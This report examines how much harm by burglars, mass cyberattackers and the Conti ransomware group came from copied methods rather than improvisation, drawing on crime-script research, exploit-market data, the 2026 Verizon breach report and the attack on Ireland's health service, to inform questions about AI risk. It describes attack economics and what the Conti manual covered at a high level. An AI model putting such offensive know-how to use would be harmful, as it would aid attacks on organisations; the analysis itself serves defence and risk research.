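# How much harm by hackers, fraudsters and insurgents came from routine methods, and what that implies for AI

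## How researchers tell routine offending from improvised offending

Many people who burgle houses, defraud strangers or break into computer networks use methods that someone else worked out. Criminologists have studied this since the 1990s by writing out, step by step, how offenders carry out particular crimes. Psychologists have studied the offenders themselves, for instance by watching how practised burglars search a house. Both want to know which parts of an offence offenders carry out from habit or instruction, and which parts they have to improvise.

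Some people hold that an AI system becomes dangerous on its own only once it can handle unforeseen obstacles. The record of human offenders is one way to test this claim. If people have done great harm by following other people's methods and hardly improvising, an AI system might not need much skill at improvising either, but the claim looks stronger if the harm depended on offenders who adapted or invented. Whether evidence about people applies to software is a separate question, which arises only once there is some way to split an offence into steps and judge how much thought each one took.

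### Crime scripts

Researchers usually use crime scripts, which are step-by-step accounts of how offenders carry out a type of offence, from preparation to getting away. The idea began in computer science. In *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975), Roger Schank argued that a program would need information about how familiar situations normally go in order to understand a short story. His main example was a restaurant script with four roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes, in which the customer comes in and sits down, orders, eats, and then pays and leaves. Each action makes the next one possible. Anyone who knows the script and hears that John went into a restaurant and ordered a hamburger will assume that he sat down. In Bower's (1979) summary of the theory, people learn hundreds of these scripts from their own experience or other people's.

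Schank's scripts have branches. In a cafeteria the customer picks up the food instead of ordering it, and some customers put the meal on a bill; only eating and paying are essential. Even complaining about the food has its own small script. Acting outside a script requires a plan, and Schank illustrated the difference with a hungry bear. A bear that has always lived in the same forest, near a bees' nest full of honey, follows a script when it goes where it has always gone. A bear new to the woods knows only what it likes to eat, so it must plan, using general knowledge about finding things, reaching them and taking them. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) also distinguished scripts for mundane situations from plans for novel ones. Asking how much crime is routine is roughly the same as asking how often offenders follow scripts rather than make plans.

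The criminologist Derek Cornish applied the idea to crime in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). He worked in situational crime prevention, which tries to make offences harder, riskier or less rewarding rather than change the offender's character. People who design such measures need to know where they could interrupt an offence, but in 1994 they often had only fragmentary information. Cornish proposed a general sequence of stages: preparation, entry to the setting, waiting for the right conditions or creating them, the actions that lead up to the crime, the crime itself, its aftermath, and exit. He illustrated it with a mugging on the subway. The sequence is useful even when evidence is thin, because researchers can see which stages they lack information about and ask about them.

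Cornish also warned against scripts that are too general. A joyrider and a thief who exports cars both commit car theft, but they want different cars and do different things with them afterwards. He advised researchers to start with one instance of a specific crime, add similar instances, and generalise slowly.

Cornish suggested that interviewers let offenders tell the story freely and then probe for the steps they leave out. He wanted researchers to ask about real occasions, including failed and abandoned attempts, because hypothetical questions reveal little of the improvisation and the mistakes. Researchers then merge the individual accounts into a group script that gives the normal order of events. Other researchers use court files. Transcripts of Dutch phishing cases, for example, yielded two scripts, one in which the offenders went after the victim's bank card and PIN and another in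 which they went after the codes that confirm a transfer. Rogerson, in a thesis, used cluster analysis to group offences by similarities in the recorded method. Researchers can also compare scripts. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet* (2023), a review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, identifies three elements that recur across different frauds: communicating with the victim, recruiting enablers, and using money mules (people who pass stolen money through their own accounts).

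These methods are inexact. Dehghanniri and Borrion confirmed in *Crime scripting* (2021) that the approach is increasingly popular, but they noted in a separate paper that no publication described the whole process of making a script. Madarie (2024) sees little agreement on how to make a script or what it should look like, and so has doubts about the method's reliability and validity. Two researchers working from the same court files could well produce different scripts.

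Script analysis itself also leans towards routine. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, point out that merging many accounts averages out the finer variation between them, and that researchers who lack detailed evidence sometimes fill the gaps by imagining themselves in the offender's place. Cornish thought stable, well-developed methods were the most useful to study for prevention. A published script is therefore good evidence that a usual way of committing the crime exists, but much weaker evidence that any given offender kept to it.

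Cornish saw scripts as flexible. Restaurants are set up to help customers through the script, but victims, police and locks obstruct offenders, so experienced offenders keep a stock of quick alternatives for the troubles they can foresee. His example was "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, which has at least five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. With just two ways to carry out each scene there are 32 possible routes, though in practice a few tried and tested combinations dominate. Ekblom and Gill calculate that ten decision points with three options each give 59,049 variations, and they wonder whether this is still a script or rather "a field of improvisations".

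The number of variations in an offender's method does not show whether the offender is improvising, because choosing among three known options differs from working out a fourth. A burglar who has decided in advance what to do about a locked door is still following a script, however many branches it has. Ekblom and Gill make much the same distinction between the "Plan B" choices built into a procedure and the improvisation that begins when an offender's existing skills are not enough to achieve the goal.

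### What practice does to an offender's decisions

Scripts describe what offenders do, while research on offender expertise studies how they think. Burglary is the best-studied case. Claire Nee, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, has spent much of her career on evidence that complicates a long-standing argument in criminology, associated with Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi, that crime is easy and takes no special skill.

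Nee and Meenaghan interviewed 50 experienced burglars for *Expert decision making in burglars* (2006). Forty-five had a predictable pattern of searching a house, and 37 described their searches, without prompting, in words that suggested they searched automatically. Psychologists call a skill automatic when it no longer needs conscious attention, like changing gear for an experienced driver. *Understanding expertise in burglars* (Nee, 2015), a review of three to four decades of research, describes burglars who size up houses out of habit during an ordinary day.

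People struggle to report what they do without thinking, so interviews are a poor way to tell routine offending from improvised offending, and researchers began to observe behaviour directly. In *New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments*, Nee, White and colleagues had six former burglars and six students carry out mock burglaries in a real house and in a computer simulation of it. The former burglars moved systematically and took fewer, more valuable things, while the students wandered.

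Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019) later ran a much larger test, reported in *Learning on the job*. They built a virtual street of five terraced houses and asked three groups to burgle one of them: 56 experienced burglars in prison, 50 other prisoners, and 55 people from the community matched to the offenders on age, income and type of job. The software logged where each person went, for how long, and what they took.

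| | Burglars | Other offenders | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before choosing a house | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose an end-of-terrace house | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Went in at the rear | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Average time inside | 498 s | 511 s | 403 s |
| Items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Average value of the haul | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |

The burglars looked around more of the street than the other groups in about the same time, and they favoured houses at the end of the row far more. About a quarter of them found the most valuable items in the house, which the researchers had hidden in a filing cabinet; far fewer people in the other groups did. But the burglars were not faster, and their haul was not worth more. Nee and colleagues say this is because the non-offenders grabbed televisions and computers, which the simulation allowed and a real street might not. That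 is plausible, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the result.

The evidence for some of the other differences is weaker than for the choice of house. The paper reports a probability of 0.04 for the difference in rear entry, but a chi-square of 5.19 on two degrees of freedom ordinarily gives about 0.07. The burglars spent more of their time on the floor with the main bedrooms than on any other, but the three groups' times on each floor did not differ significantly. The test is also slightly circular, because the researchers used what people said during the virtual burglary as one of several signs of who counted as an expert.

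Together, the experiment and the interviews are fairly good evidence that practised burglars share a routine, at least in how they choose a house and what they look for. The experiment provides little evidence about improvisation, because nobody came home during the virtual burglary, and Nee and colleagues mention an unexpected neighbour and an unusual layout only as ideas for later experiments. In their theory, routine can help with improvisation, because a person who can search a house without thinking about it has attention to spare for a surprise. One burglar described watching for the police and then getting absorbed in the job, and added, "I cross that bridge when I come to it."

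### Terms from computer security

Computer break-ins have scripts too. For *Examining the cyclical nature of crimes*, researchers interviewed cybersecurity experts about how data thieves move through an organisation's network. The phases the experts described resembled those in the security industry's models.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break into a system. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has issued a fix. Commodity malware is harmful software that its makers sell, rent or give away and that many offenders use.

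A "zero-day" attack exploits a flaw for which no patch yet exists, which doesn't show that the attacker was ingenious. Somebody had to find the flaw and write the exploit, but the attacker may have bought the exploit and followed the instructions.

ATT&CK is a public catalogue, kept by the American organisation MITRE, of techniques that defenders have seen attackers use. It is roughly a list of the steps that make up crime scripts. If every technique used in a break-in appears in the catalogue, none of them was new, but the attacker may still have had to improvise when combining them or when something did not work.

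### Four labels for the steps of an offence

Criminology has no agreed terms for how much thought a step took, so the rest of this report uses four working labels to compare offences as different as fraud and roadside bombing.

In a copied step, the offender uses an existing tool or playbook as it is. A playbook is a set of written or recorded instructions that one offender gives another. In an adjusted step, the offender fits a known method to the target by choosing among known options. In an improvised step, the offender works out a response on the spot to an obstacle the method did not cover. An invention is a new method that somebody develops before the offence and others can then copy.

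Burglars do not usually work from written instructions, so a step in a burglary counts here as "copied" if the burglar learned it from others or has done it the same way many times. The example below shows how an ordinary burglary might break down under that definition. It is made up, but everything except the interruption and the sale follows what burglars did or described in Nee's research.

| Step | What the burglar does | Label |
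|---|---|---|
| Looking around | Notices likely houses while going about the day, as always | Copied |
| Choosing a house | Weighs familiar signs of wealth, access and absence | Adjusted |
| Getting in | Picks, from the ways in already known, the one that suits this house | Adjusted |
| Searching | Goes to the bedrooms first, in the usual order | Copied |
| Choosing what to take | Keeps to small valuables | Copied |
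| Interruption | A neighbour walks in with a key; the burglar makes up a story | Improvised |
| Leaving | Goes out the way they came in | Copied |
| Selling | Takes the goods to the usual buyer | Copied |

This burglar copied five steps, adjusted two, improvised one and invented none. Somebody had worked out each of the copied methods long before.

The interruption shows how fine the line can be. The step would count as adjusted if the burglar had run by an escape route chosen beforehand, and as copied if the burglar had told the same story to other neighbours before. The label depends on what the offender already knew, which a police report may not record. Ekblom and Gill observe that people improvise by building new responses out of skills they already have. Cornish describes how improvisation can also become routine, since a chance opportunity, such as holding up a petrol station during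 a joyride, may become a regular part of later offences.

Counting labels doesn't show how much the improvising mattered. In this case, the one step in eight that was improvised may have decided whether the burglar went home or to prison. But an offender who meets a surprise can often leave, and Cornish notes that people who do this often enough come to follow a standing rule about when to abandon an attempt.

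Suppose each of the eight steps carries an independent 5 per cent chance of an obstacle the method does not cover. The chance of meeting no such obstacle is 0.95 to the power of 8, or about 66 per cent. An offender who cannot improvise and walks away at the first surprise would still finish about two attempts in three, and could try another house after a failure. (Criminologists call a blocked offender's move to another place, time, target or method displacement.) If the chance of a surprise were 30 per cent a step, the offender would finish only about 6 per cent of attempts. These figures are invented, but in general improvisation matters most where surprises are common, where a failed attempt has serious consequences, or where the offender wants one particular target.

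### Three cautions about measurement

The share of incidents that are routine can differ greatly from the share of damage they cause. Imagine 1,000 break-ins, of which 990 follow a known method from start to finish and cost £1,000 each, while the other ten involve some improvisation and cost £500,000 each. Routine break-ins make up 99 per cent of the incidents but only about a sixth of the losses. The reverse can happen just as easily, if one copied tool does enormous damage and the improvised attacks do little. Incidents are easier to count than losses, so the figures that are easiest to find tend to be less useful for measuring harm.

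Studies also cover mostly the offenders who were caught, or at least the offences that somebody detected. Nee and colleagues cite figures from 2009 and 2013 showing that police cleared up 13 per cent of burglaries in the United States and 17 per cent in England and Wales. They reasonably defend burglary research by pointing out that 17 of their 56 burglars had no conviction for burglary, and that interviews with active burglars give much the same picture as interviews in prison. That defence does not help much with computer crime, where a break-in that nobody notices leaves no case to study. It is hard to say how this biases the evidence. Security software is better at recognising known tools than new ones, which would make crime look more routine than it is, but investigators prefer to write at length about unusual cases, which would make it look more inventive.

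A method that is new to an offender may already be in use elsewhere. Ekblom and Gill distinguish between how one person acquires a procedure and how the procedure spreads and changes across many people. Cornish gives the example of British joyriders who began setting fire to the cars they had stolen. He thinks they may have borrowed the practice from armed robbers or terrorists, who had practical reasons for it, and kept it up for the excitement. It would have looked like a new idea to a local police force seeing it for the first time. It is also possible to mistake improvisation for copying. If two people who have never met each work out the same trick under pressure, both have improvised, even though only one was first. So "improvised" has to mean that the offender had to work out the method, and "invention" that nobody had used it before. The two are especially easy to confuse in software.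 Ekblom and Gill mention tools that let people who cannot program generate customised computer viruses. Such a virus may be new to every security firm, even though the person who made it only used an existing tool.

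## Mass attacks on known software flaws

Most people who attack computers over the internet have no particular victim in mind. They try the same exploit on many machines and make money from the ones where it works. Security companies log these attempts automatically, so researchers have millions of records, far more than they have of burglaries. With so many, they can study how often attackers as a group move on to a new exploit.

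Computer security experts have long assumed that somebody will eventually exploit any vulnerability that exists. The assumption goes back to a 1983 paper on cryptographic protocols by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, and it still underlies official advice to fix every severe vulnerability. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that the assumption is wrong for mass attackers, whom they call "work-averse". Writing a reliable exploit takes skill and time, so these attackers keep using one that works until another is worth the effort.

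### When a new exploit is worth making

The model starts with N machines. A fraction θ of them have the vulnerability that the attacker's current exploit uses. Over time their owners install the fix, or get antivirus software that blocks the exploit. If this happens at a rate λ, the number of machines still open to attack after time t is

N·θ·e^(−λt)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, in which a constant share of what remains disappears in each period. Suppose that N is a million, θ is 20 per cent and λ is 1.9 a year (all numbers here are invented). The attacker starts with 200,000 vulnerable machines and has about 77,000 left after six months and about 30,000 after a year.

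Each vulnerable machine earns the attacker an amount r per year. Keeping an old exploit working costs very little, because software can disguise it from antivirus programs in minutes. A new exploit has a fixed upfront cost C. The attacker discounts future income at a rate δ, since money next year is worth less than money now.

The decision then depends on how many machines the new exploit would add. Call the extra fraction Δθ. If the new vulnerability is in the same version of the same program as the old one, the attacker could already reach those machines, and Δθ is zero. In the published rule, the attacker postpones making the exploit if

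C/(rN) > δ·Δθ/(λ+δ)

There is a slip in this. C is a sum of money and rN is money per year, so the left-hand side is a length of time, while the right-hand side is a plain number. The proof is in a longer working paper by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, and a factor of δ goes missing from the cost term between two of its last lines. With the factor restored, the attacker postpones if

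C > r·N·Δθ/(λ+δ)

The right-hand side is the attacker's total future income from the newly reachable machines, after allowing for patching and discounting. Under this rule, an attacker doesn't make an exploit that costs more than it will bring in.

In the same example, let r be $1 a year, δ be 0.1 a year and the cost of a new exploit be $15,000. Since λ+δ is 2 a year, each extra machine is worth 50 cents over its lifetime.

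| The new exploit would work on | Extra machines | Lifetime revenue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version already under attack | 0 | $0 | Postpone |
| An old version that few people still use | 20,000 | $10,000 | Postpone |
| A different, popular program | 50,000 | $25,000 | Make it |

Under the printed rule, the attacker would pay at most $2,500 for the exploit in the last row, so the error makes attackers look lazier than they should. The error does not change the direction of any effect. Attackers still wait longer when exploits cost more and wait less when a new exploit opens up more machines. The researchers went on to test both predictions.

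The rule also doesn't predict how long an attacker will wait. The term for machines the attacker can already reach cancels out of the algebra, so an attacker deciding about one new exploit should make it immediately or not at all. To get a waiting time, Allodi and colleagues add the condition that the attacker stops waiting once the gain from further delay falls to what a single machine earns. With this condition, they predict delays of more than 100 days. That number is hard to reproduce from the discount rates they quote, so it makes more sense to rely on the delays they observed.

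### Two million pairs of attacks

The data come from Symantec, a large American security company. Its software reported the attacks it recognised on more than a million computers whose owners had agreed to share data, and the researchers could follow each computer for up to three years. They extracted the data in July 2013, matched each type of attack to the vulnerability it targeted, and discarded 112 of the 1,573 types because those could refer to more than one vulnerability.

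They then compared pairs of attacks on the same computers to see what had changed between the earlier attack and the later one. After they grouped similar computers, the main analysis had 2,324,500 observations. Three kinds of pair matter for the theory.

| The later attack is on | What the attacker needs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The same vulnerability | Nothing new | Most common |
| A different vulnerability, in another version of the program | A new exploit that reaches new machines | Less common |
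| A different vulnerability, in the same version | A new exploit that reaches no new machines | Almost never |

Repeat attacks on the same vulnerability were the most common kind for every type of software. For browser plug-ins, the other two kinds also followed the predicted order. For servers, their frequencies were too close to rank, and for office software, neither appeared.

Attackers also kept using the same exploits for a long time. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, both used the same exploit in about 20 per cent of cases. The later attack became more likely to target a new vulnerability than the old one only after around 800 days. The records identify the vulnerability but not the code, so some of these repeats may have been different exploits for the same flaw.

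Internet Explorer was an exception to the prediction, because attackers used different vulnerabilities in the same version more often than vulnerabilities in different versions. A single pair of vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7 was responsible. The two were very similar, and the researchers found exploits for them in a public collection that had essentially the same code, rearranged and with the variables renamed. The additional exploit took almost no work to make, and a work-averse attacker might bother to make one only in that situation.

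This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the result, and the attackers may not have used the code in the public collection. It also shows that counting new exploits can be misleading. A log would record an attack on a new vulnerability, even though the attack used an existing exploit that someone had only adjusted.

### How far the records can be trusted

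These results come from a regression, in which Allodi and colleagues estimated how several factors together relate to the number of machines that each pair of attacks hit. Their fullest model explains only about 13 per cent of the variation in that number (R² = 0.13), and most of that comes from background variables such as the country and how often a computer was attacked. Without those variables, the model explains about 1.7 per cent (R² = 0.017).

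With the background variables included, all four effects are in the predicted direction. But with 2.3 million observations almost any effect is statistically significant, and some of these are small. An extra year between two attacks, for instance, goes with about 9 per cent fewer machines. The simple comparison of pairs is more persuasive than the regression.

Mass attackers seem to avoid the hardest exploits, but they don't stick to the easiest ones. In the working paper's data, Allodi and colleagues classify about 1 per cent of the later attacks as aimed at high-complexity vulnerabilities, 66 per cent at medium-complexity ones and 33 per cent at low-complexity ones. About 90 per cent of the later attacks were on plug-ins, so most of the evidence is about one kind of software, at a time when browsers relied on it heavily.

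The data are also biased towards routine attacks, because Symantec's software logged only the attacks it recognised. The records count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and do not include losses. They are good evidence that most mass attacks repeated old methods, but not that such attacks did most of the damage.

### The market for exploits

Years before researchers had a model of this pattern, studies that Allodi and colleagues cite had found mass attacks on only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. Allodi and Etalle (2017) collected similar results in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*. Exploit kits, which are web servers that try ready-made exploits on visitors, drove millions of attacks, yet the typical kit held only three or four exploits by the mid-2010s.

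The few zero-days in these records follow the same pattern. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched a worldwide history of attacks and found fewer than twenty zero-days. Two accounted for about two million attacks, and the rest were around 100,000 times rarer. Somebody had to invent the exploits for those two, but almost all of the two million attacks must have reused them.

Many attackers bought their exploits. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months building a believable identity to get into a closed Russian-language forum. The forum, which the paper calls RuMarket to protect the research, had records of trade from July 2010 to April 2017. Exploits cost between $150 and $8,000. Some vendors sold a single exploit for the buyer to customise, and others included exploits in a malware package. Vendors of exploit kits rented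 them out for a week to a month at far lower prices. About 84 per cent of the entries were for exploits that also appeared in Symantec's records of mass attacks.

When one vendor asked $3,000 for a Windows exploit, the forum's administrators blocked the sale because the exploit would be public within a day or so, if it wasn't already. "Such sales are prohibited," they added. In a random sample of 50 posts, Allodi found advertisements for 35 identifiable exploits. Only one was supposedly a zero-day, and there was no sign that anyone had bought it. This may be weak evidence about zero-days in general, because the forum catered to people who wanted to infect computers in bulk.

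Judging by the average dates in the paper, exploits were put up for sale on the forum about a year and a half after their vulnerabilities became public, although this includes old exploits that vendors put into new packages. The delay was already shrinking during those seven years, while prices and the number of vendors were rising.

The Symantec results may reflect a shortage of people who can write exploits, rather than attackers' aversion to work. If very few people can write them, everyone else has to wait. Allodi and colleagues doubt this explanation because several vendors on the forum competed to sell different exploits. But the forum data cover just 23 vendors in seven years, and some of them may have been reselling other people's work, so the explanation seems quite possible. Allodi and colleagues also mention that the people who supply the parts of an attack may be hard to find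 and deal with.

On any of these explanations, nearly all mass attackers depend on methods that somebody else worked out. Their work divides up roughly as follows.

| Step | Who does it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the first exploit for a vulnerability | A specialist | Invention, or adjusted if it reworks an older exploit |
| Getting hold of the exploit | The attacker, who buys or rents it | Copied |
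| Adding malware and choosing which machines to aim at | The attacker | Adjusted |
| Disguising the code | The attacker, with an automatic tool | Copied |
| Replacing an exploit that no longer pays | The attacker, who picks another from the market | Adjusted |

No step here is labelled "improvised", but most improvisation would not show up in the data. If an attacker ran into a problem and found a way round it, the logs would at best contain one more attack.

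### Attackers who want a particular target

Mass attackers can ignore their failures because they can always try another machine. Attackers who want to get into one particular organisation can't do that, and Allodi and colleagues leave them out of the model. They may study the target, look for a zero-day that fits it and build the rest of the attack around what they find. They account for a small fraction of attacks but may do much more damage per attack.

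Allodi and Etalle call the two types "commodified" and "tailored" attacks, and give the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid as an example of a tailored one. The hackers first broke into only the power companies' office networks. They then spent many months exploring before they reached the separate networks that controlled the grid.

A small model in the same paper covers the choice between stopping after the break-in and going further. Suppose the attacker values complete success at V and gets a fraction α of that from the break-in alone. Going on costs C₂, takes time t and succeeds with probability p, so it is worth an extra

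p·(1−α)·V·e^(−δt) − C₂

The paper uses V = 1,000, p = 0.8, δ = 0.8 and C₂ = 200. If the break-in alone delivers half the value, continuing the attack is worth 400·e^(−0.8t) − 200, which is positive only if the attacker can finish within about 0.87 units of time. If the break-in delivers 90 per cent of the value, continuing loses money from the start. An attacker who can get most of a ransom by locking the office computers therefore has no reason to spend months learning about the rest of the network, while a state that wants to turn off the power has a reason to do so and is able to wait.

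This toy model has no data behind it, but it fits the earlier point that improvisation matters most when the offender wants one particular target. Not everyone who is after money can rely on old methods, though. Allodi and colleagues contrast web attackers with criminals who attack chip-and-PIN payment cards. Those criminals need physical access to the cards, have only a few exploits to choose from, and update them quickly.

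### How breaches start in 2026

The Symantec records are now more than thirteen years old. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the latest edition of the American telecoms company's annual study, covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 per cent of breaches, making this the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives the previous edition's figure as 20 per cent, and reports that the share of breaches starting with stolen credentials, such as passwords, fell from 22 to 13 per cent.

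Part of the fall in stolen credentials comes from a change in counting. Security Point Break (2026), a security news site, notes that Verizon moved pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win the victim's trust, into a separate category. Passwork, which sells password-management software, explains that the figure also covers only the first recorded action in a breach, so it leaves out attackers who used stolen credentials later. The rise in exploitation is harder to attribute to counting, since it had been going on for several years. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that exploitation grew by 180 per cent in the 2024 edition, to more than 15 per cent of breaches.

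Defenders have meanwhile become slower. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of the critical ones in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the median time to patch grew by 11 days. Organisations also had more to fix. The median organisation faced 16 of these vulnerabilities, up from 11 a year earlier, according to Passwork. Verizon, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Hackers are still trying to trick people to exploit an organization's systems* (2026), says there are "often too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them".

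Commentators disagree about the cause. CPO Magazine blames slow patching more than AI, because the data end in October 2025, before the AI advances of 2026. But AI models could write code by 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Verizon thought attackers might already be using AI to find and exploit more vulnerabilities.

The work-averse model helps show why a rising share of exploitation cannot settle this. In the example above, nobody made an exploit that would reach 20,000 extra machines, because it was worth $10,000 and cost $15,000 to write. If patching slowed and λ fell from 1.9 to 1.1 a year, the same exploit would be worth about $16,700 and somebody would make it. Somebody would also make it if patching stayed as it was and the cost of writing the exploit fell to $9,000. Either change would increase the number of break-ins through vulnerabilities. Slower patching would do so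 even without new exploits, because old ones would keep working for longer.

### More invention or faster copying

According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release, attackers using AI have cut the time to exploit known vulnerabilities from months to hours. This contrasts with the slow trade on the Russian forum. It is compatible with the Symantec results, which measure how long attackers keep using a vulnerability rather than how soon they start. Attackers could exploit a flaw on the day it becomes public and still be exploiting it three years later.

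Speed alone does not show how much invention is involved, because only the first exploit for a vulnerability requires any. A much shorter delay could mean that exploit writers have become faster or that their work reaches other attackers sooner, and probably both have happened. Exploit writers can also learn where to look from the announcement of a known vulnerability or from its patch, while people searching for a zero-day have neither.

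The increase from 11 to 16 vulnerabilities for the median organisation is modest evidence that attackers are exploiting a wider range of flaws, which would require more exploits. It could also mean that CISA has become quicker to list them, or that organisations run more software. The low rate of patching suggests that attackers are copying existing exploits, because they have less need of new ones when three quarters of the critical vulnerabilities in the catalogue are not completely fixed.

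The 31 per cent figure includes both zero-days, which are exploited before a patch exists, and vulnerabilities that had patches available for months, so it does not measure how inventive the attackers were. Zero-days sometimes matter a great deal. ASIS International reports that Verizon attributed the surge in its 2024 edition to zero-days, including one in the file-transfer program MOVEit. A single new exploit that works on many organisations can raise the worldwide figures. Most of the resulting break-ins are repetitions, but they all depend on somebody having found the flaw.

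A better test would be to count the separate vulnerabilities behind the breaches. If a few dozen accounted for most of them, the old pattern would still hold, only at a higher speed. If attackers had spread out over thousands, exploits would have become easy enough to develop for the old assumption to come true. The model already includes this possibility, because attackers have no reason to leave any vulnerability unexploited when C falls to zero. Such a spread would also undermine the suggestion by Allodi and colleagues that defenders might block attacks on the one vulnerability that mass attackers use in a given version and worry less about the others.

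The share of breaches that start with an exploit is also a poor guide to what attackers do once inside. Intruders usually need more access than the first computer gives them. CIS, a non-profit that publishes security standards, reports in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that in 83 per cent of the incidents where intruders gained higher privileges, they did it without exploiting a vulnerability. They often relied on badly configured systems, accounts with too many permissions and stolen credentials. These vary from one organisation to the next, so an attacker who got in with a copied exploit may still have to adjust or improvise afterwards.

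## The Conti ransomware manual and the attack on Ireland's health service

In May 2021, an attack with software from Conti, a criminal group whose members worked mainly in Russian, shut down the computer systems of Ireland's public health service. Three months later, someone who had worked for the group leaked its written instructions for what to do after breaking into the first computer on a network. In early 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of the group's internal chats.

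Conti's business was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key. The attackers then demand money for the key. Groups like Conti also copy the files before encrypting them and threaten to publish the copies, so even a victim with good backups has a reason to pay.

### Who does what in a ransomware attack

Three kinds of people usually share the work of a ransomware attack. Developers write the ransomware and run the servers behind it. Access sellers break into networks and sell that access to others. Affiliates carry out the rest of the attack with the group's tools, for a share of the ransom or a fee.

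According to Collier and Clayton's *A “sophisticated attack”?* (2022), the developers supply the malware, a dashboard for following the attack, and storage for the stolen data. The affiliate has to deliver the malware, set the price, and collect and launder the money. Specialisation and easy-to-use tools have lowered the barriers to entry, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a white paper from the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency.

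Collier and Clayton rank people in cybercrime roughly by technical skill. Very few discover new kinds of attack, and most of those few work for governments, universities or security companies. Skilled intruders come next, and almost all of them work through a list of known exploits. The group Collier and Clayton call entrepreneurs does most of the direct harm, using other people's tools without needing to understand them.

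This ranking rests on examples rather than a count. It also supports the claim that attacks need little invention better than the claim that they need little skill. "Delivering the malware" to a large organisation can take weeks of work inside its network, and Collier and Clayton accept that good intruders know a lot from experience that they could not easily write down. They also say that such intruders sometimes combine known exploits in new ways.

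Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2023), in *Your files have been encrypted*, wrote a crime script for an entire ransomware attack, using 44 court documents from Dutch- and English-speaking countries and interviews with ten experts. They too found groups that outsource parts of the work and invest in malware and infrastructure, and some that offer victims customer service. Like other research on offenders who were caught, the script may be less accurate for groups the courts can't reach.

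Collier and Clayton think the main recent innovations in ransomware were attacking companies instead of individuals, and stealing data so that victims with backups still had a reason to pay. Neither needed a new technique for breaking into computers, and once one group had shown that these tactics made money, any other group could copy them.

### What the manual contained

Cisco's security research group, Talos, had native-level speakers translate the leaked files from Russian. The manual was for people already inside a company's network. It explained how to find the accounts with the most power over the network, switch off security software and use a known vulnerability to gain more control. Most of it concerned Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that companies use to test their defences. Conti had an illegally unlocked copy.

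Little of this was original. The manual drew on public sources and another Russian-language guide to attacking corporate networks, and its many grammatical mistakes suggest that it was written in a hurry. But Talos found the instructions thorough. It judged that somebody with relatively little experience could use them to break into a large company's network, and that they "could allow even amateur adversaries to carry out destructive ransomware attacks".

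This is an expert opinion about the manual, and Talos did not test how far beginners could get with it. Talos describes the leaker as a young, low-level member of the group who claimed to have no professional hacking skills and to have had no pay from Conti. There is no record of an attack that this person carried out alone, so the leaker's case is also weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the manual. The leaker also claimed to have held back the group's more private material. If that is true, affiliates had more help than the leaked files suggest.

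Talos compared the manual with ransomware attacks it had investigated. Some of the tools matched, and in at least one Conti case the attacker had probably gained access to every account on the victim's network, a goal that much of the manual covered. Other details differed. For example, the manual gave steps for turning off one security feature by hand, while attackers in real cases usually used a quick command. Some of those cases involved other groups, so the differences are only weak evidence that Conti's affiliates departed from their instructions. Experienced attackers could have found a faster way that nobody had added to the manual.

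The manual also listed several ways to find powerful accounts and more than one way to disable security software. A reader who tried another listed method after the first had failed would only be adjusting.

### Eight weeks inside the Irish network

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services. In 2021 it had about 4,000 locations, 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. Its board hired the accounting and consulting firm PwC to review the attack. The review team held 81 interviews with more than 190 people and analysed over 2,500 documents, including the findings of the security company that had investigated the break-in.

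PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) describes two attackers. The first, who specialised in getting into organisations, emailed a malicious spreadsheet on 16 March 2021 to an HSE employee, who opened it two days later. The employee had already received four emails with the same subject line since December. The second attacker, who specialised in ransomware, then took over. PwC notes that investigators often find both kinds of specialist in such attacks.

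On 23 March the attacker made sure they would still have access if the computer restarted. The investigators found no significant activity for more than five weeks after the end of March. On 7 May the attacker began to explore the network, used powerful administrator accounts and broke into the HSE's servers for the first time. Over the next five days the attacker got into the systems of seven hospitals, and then spent a day or two opening folders and copying files.

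None of this was subtle. PwC calls the attacker's actions "noisy and 'unstealthy'", and several people received warnings.

| Date in 2021 | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software on the first infected computer detected Cobalt Strike and another tool common in ransomware attacks | The software only monitored threats, so it blocked nothing |
| 7 May | The antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers | The HSE did not notice until its security supplier pointed it out on 12 and 13 May |
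| 10 May | A hospital asked its own supplier about similar alerts | The supplier replied that the risk was low, and the hospital did not investigate |
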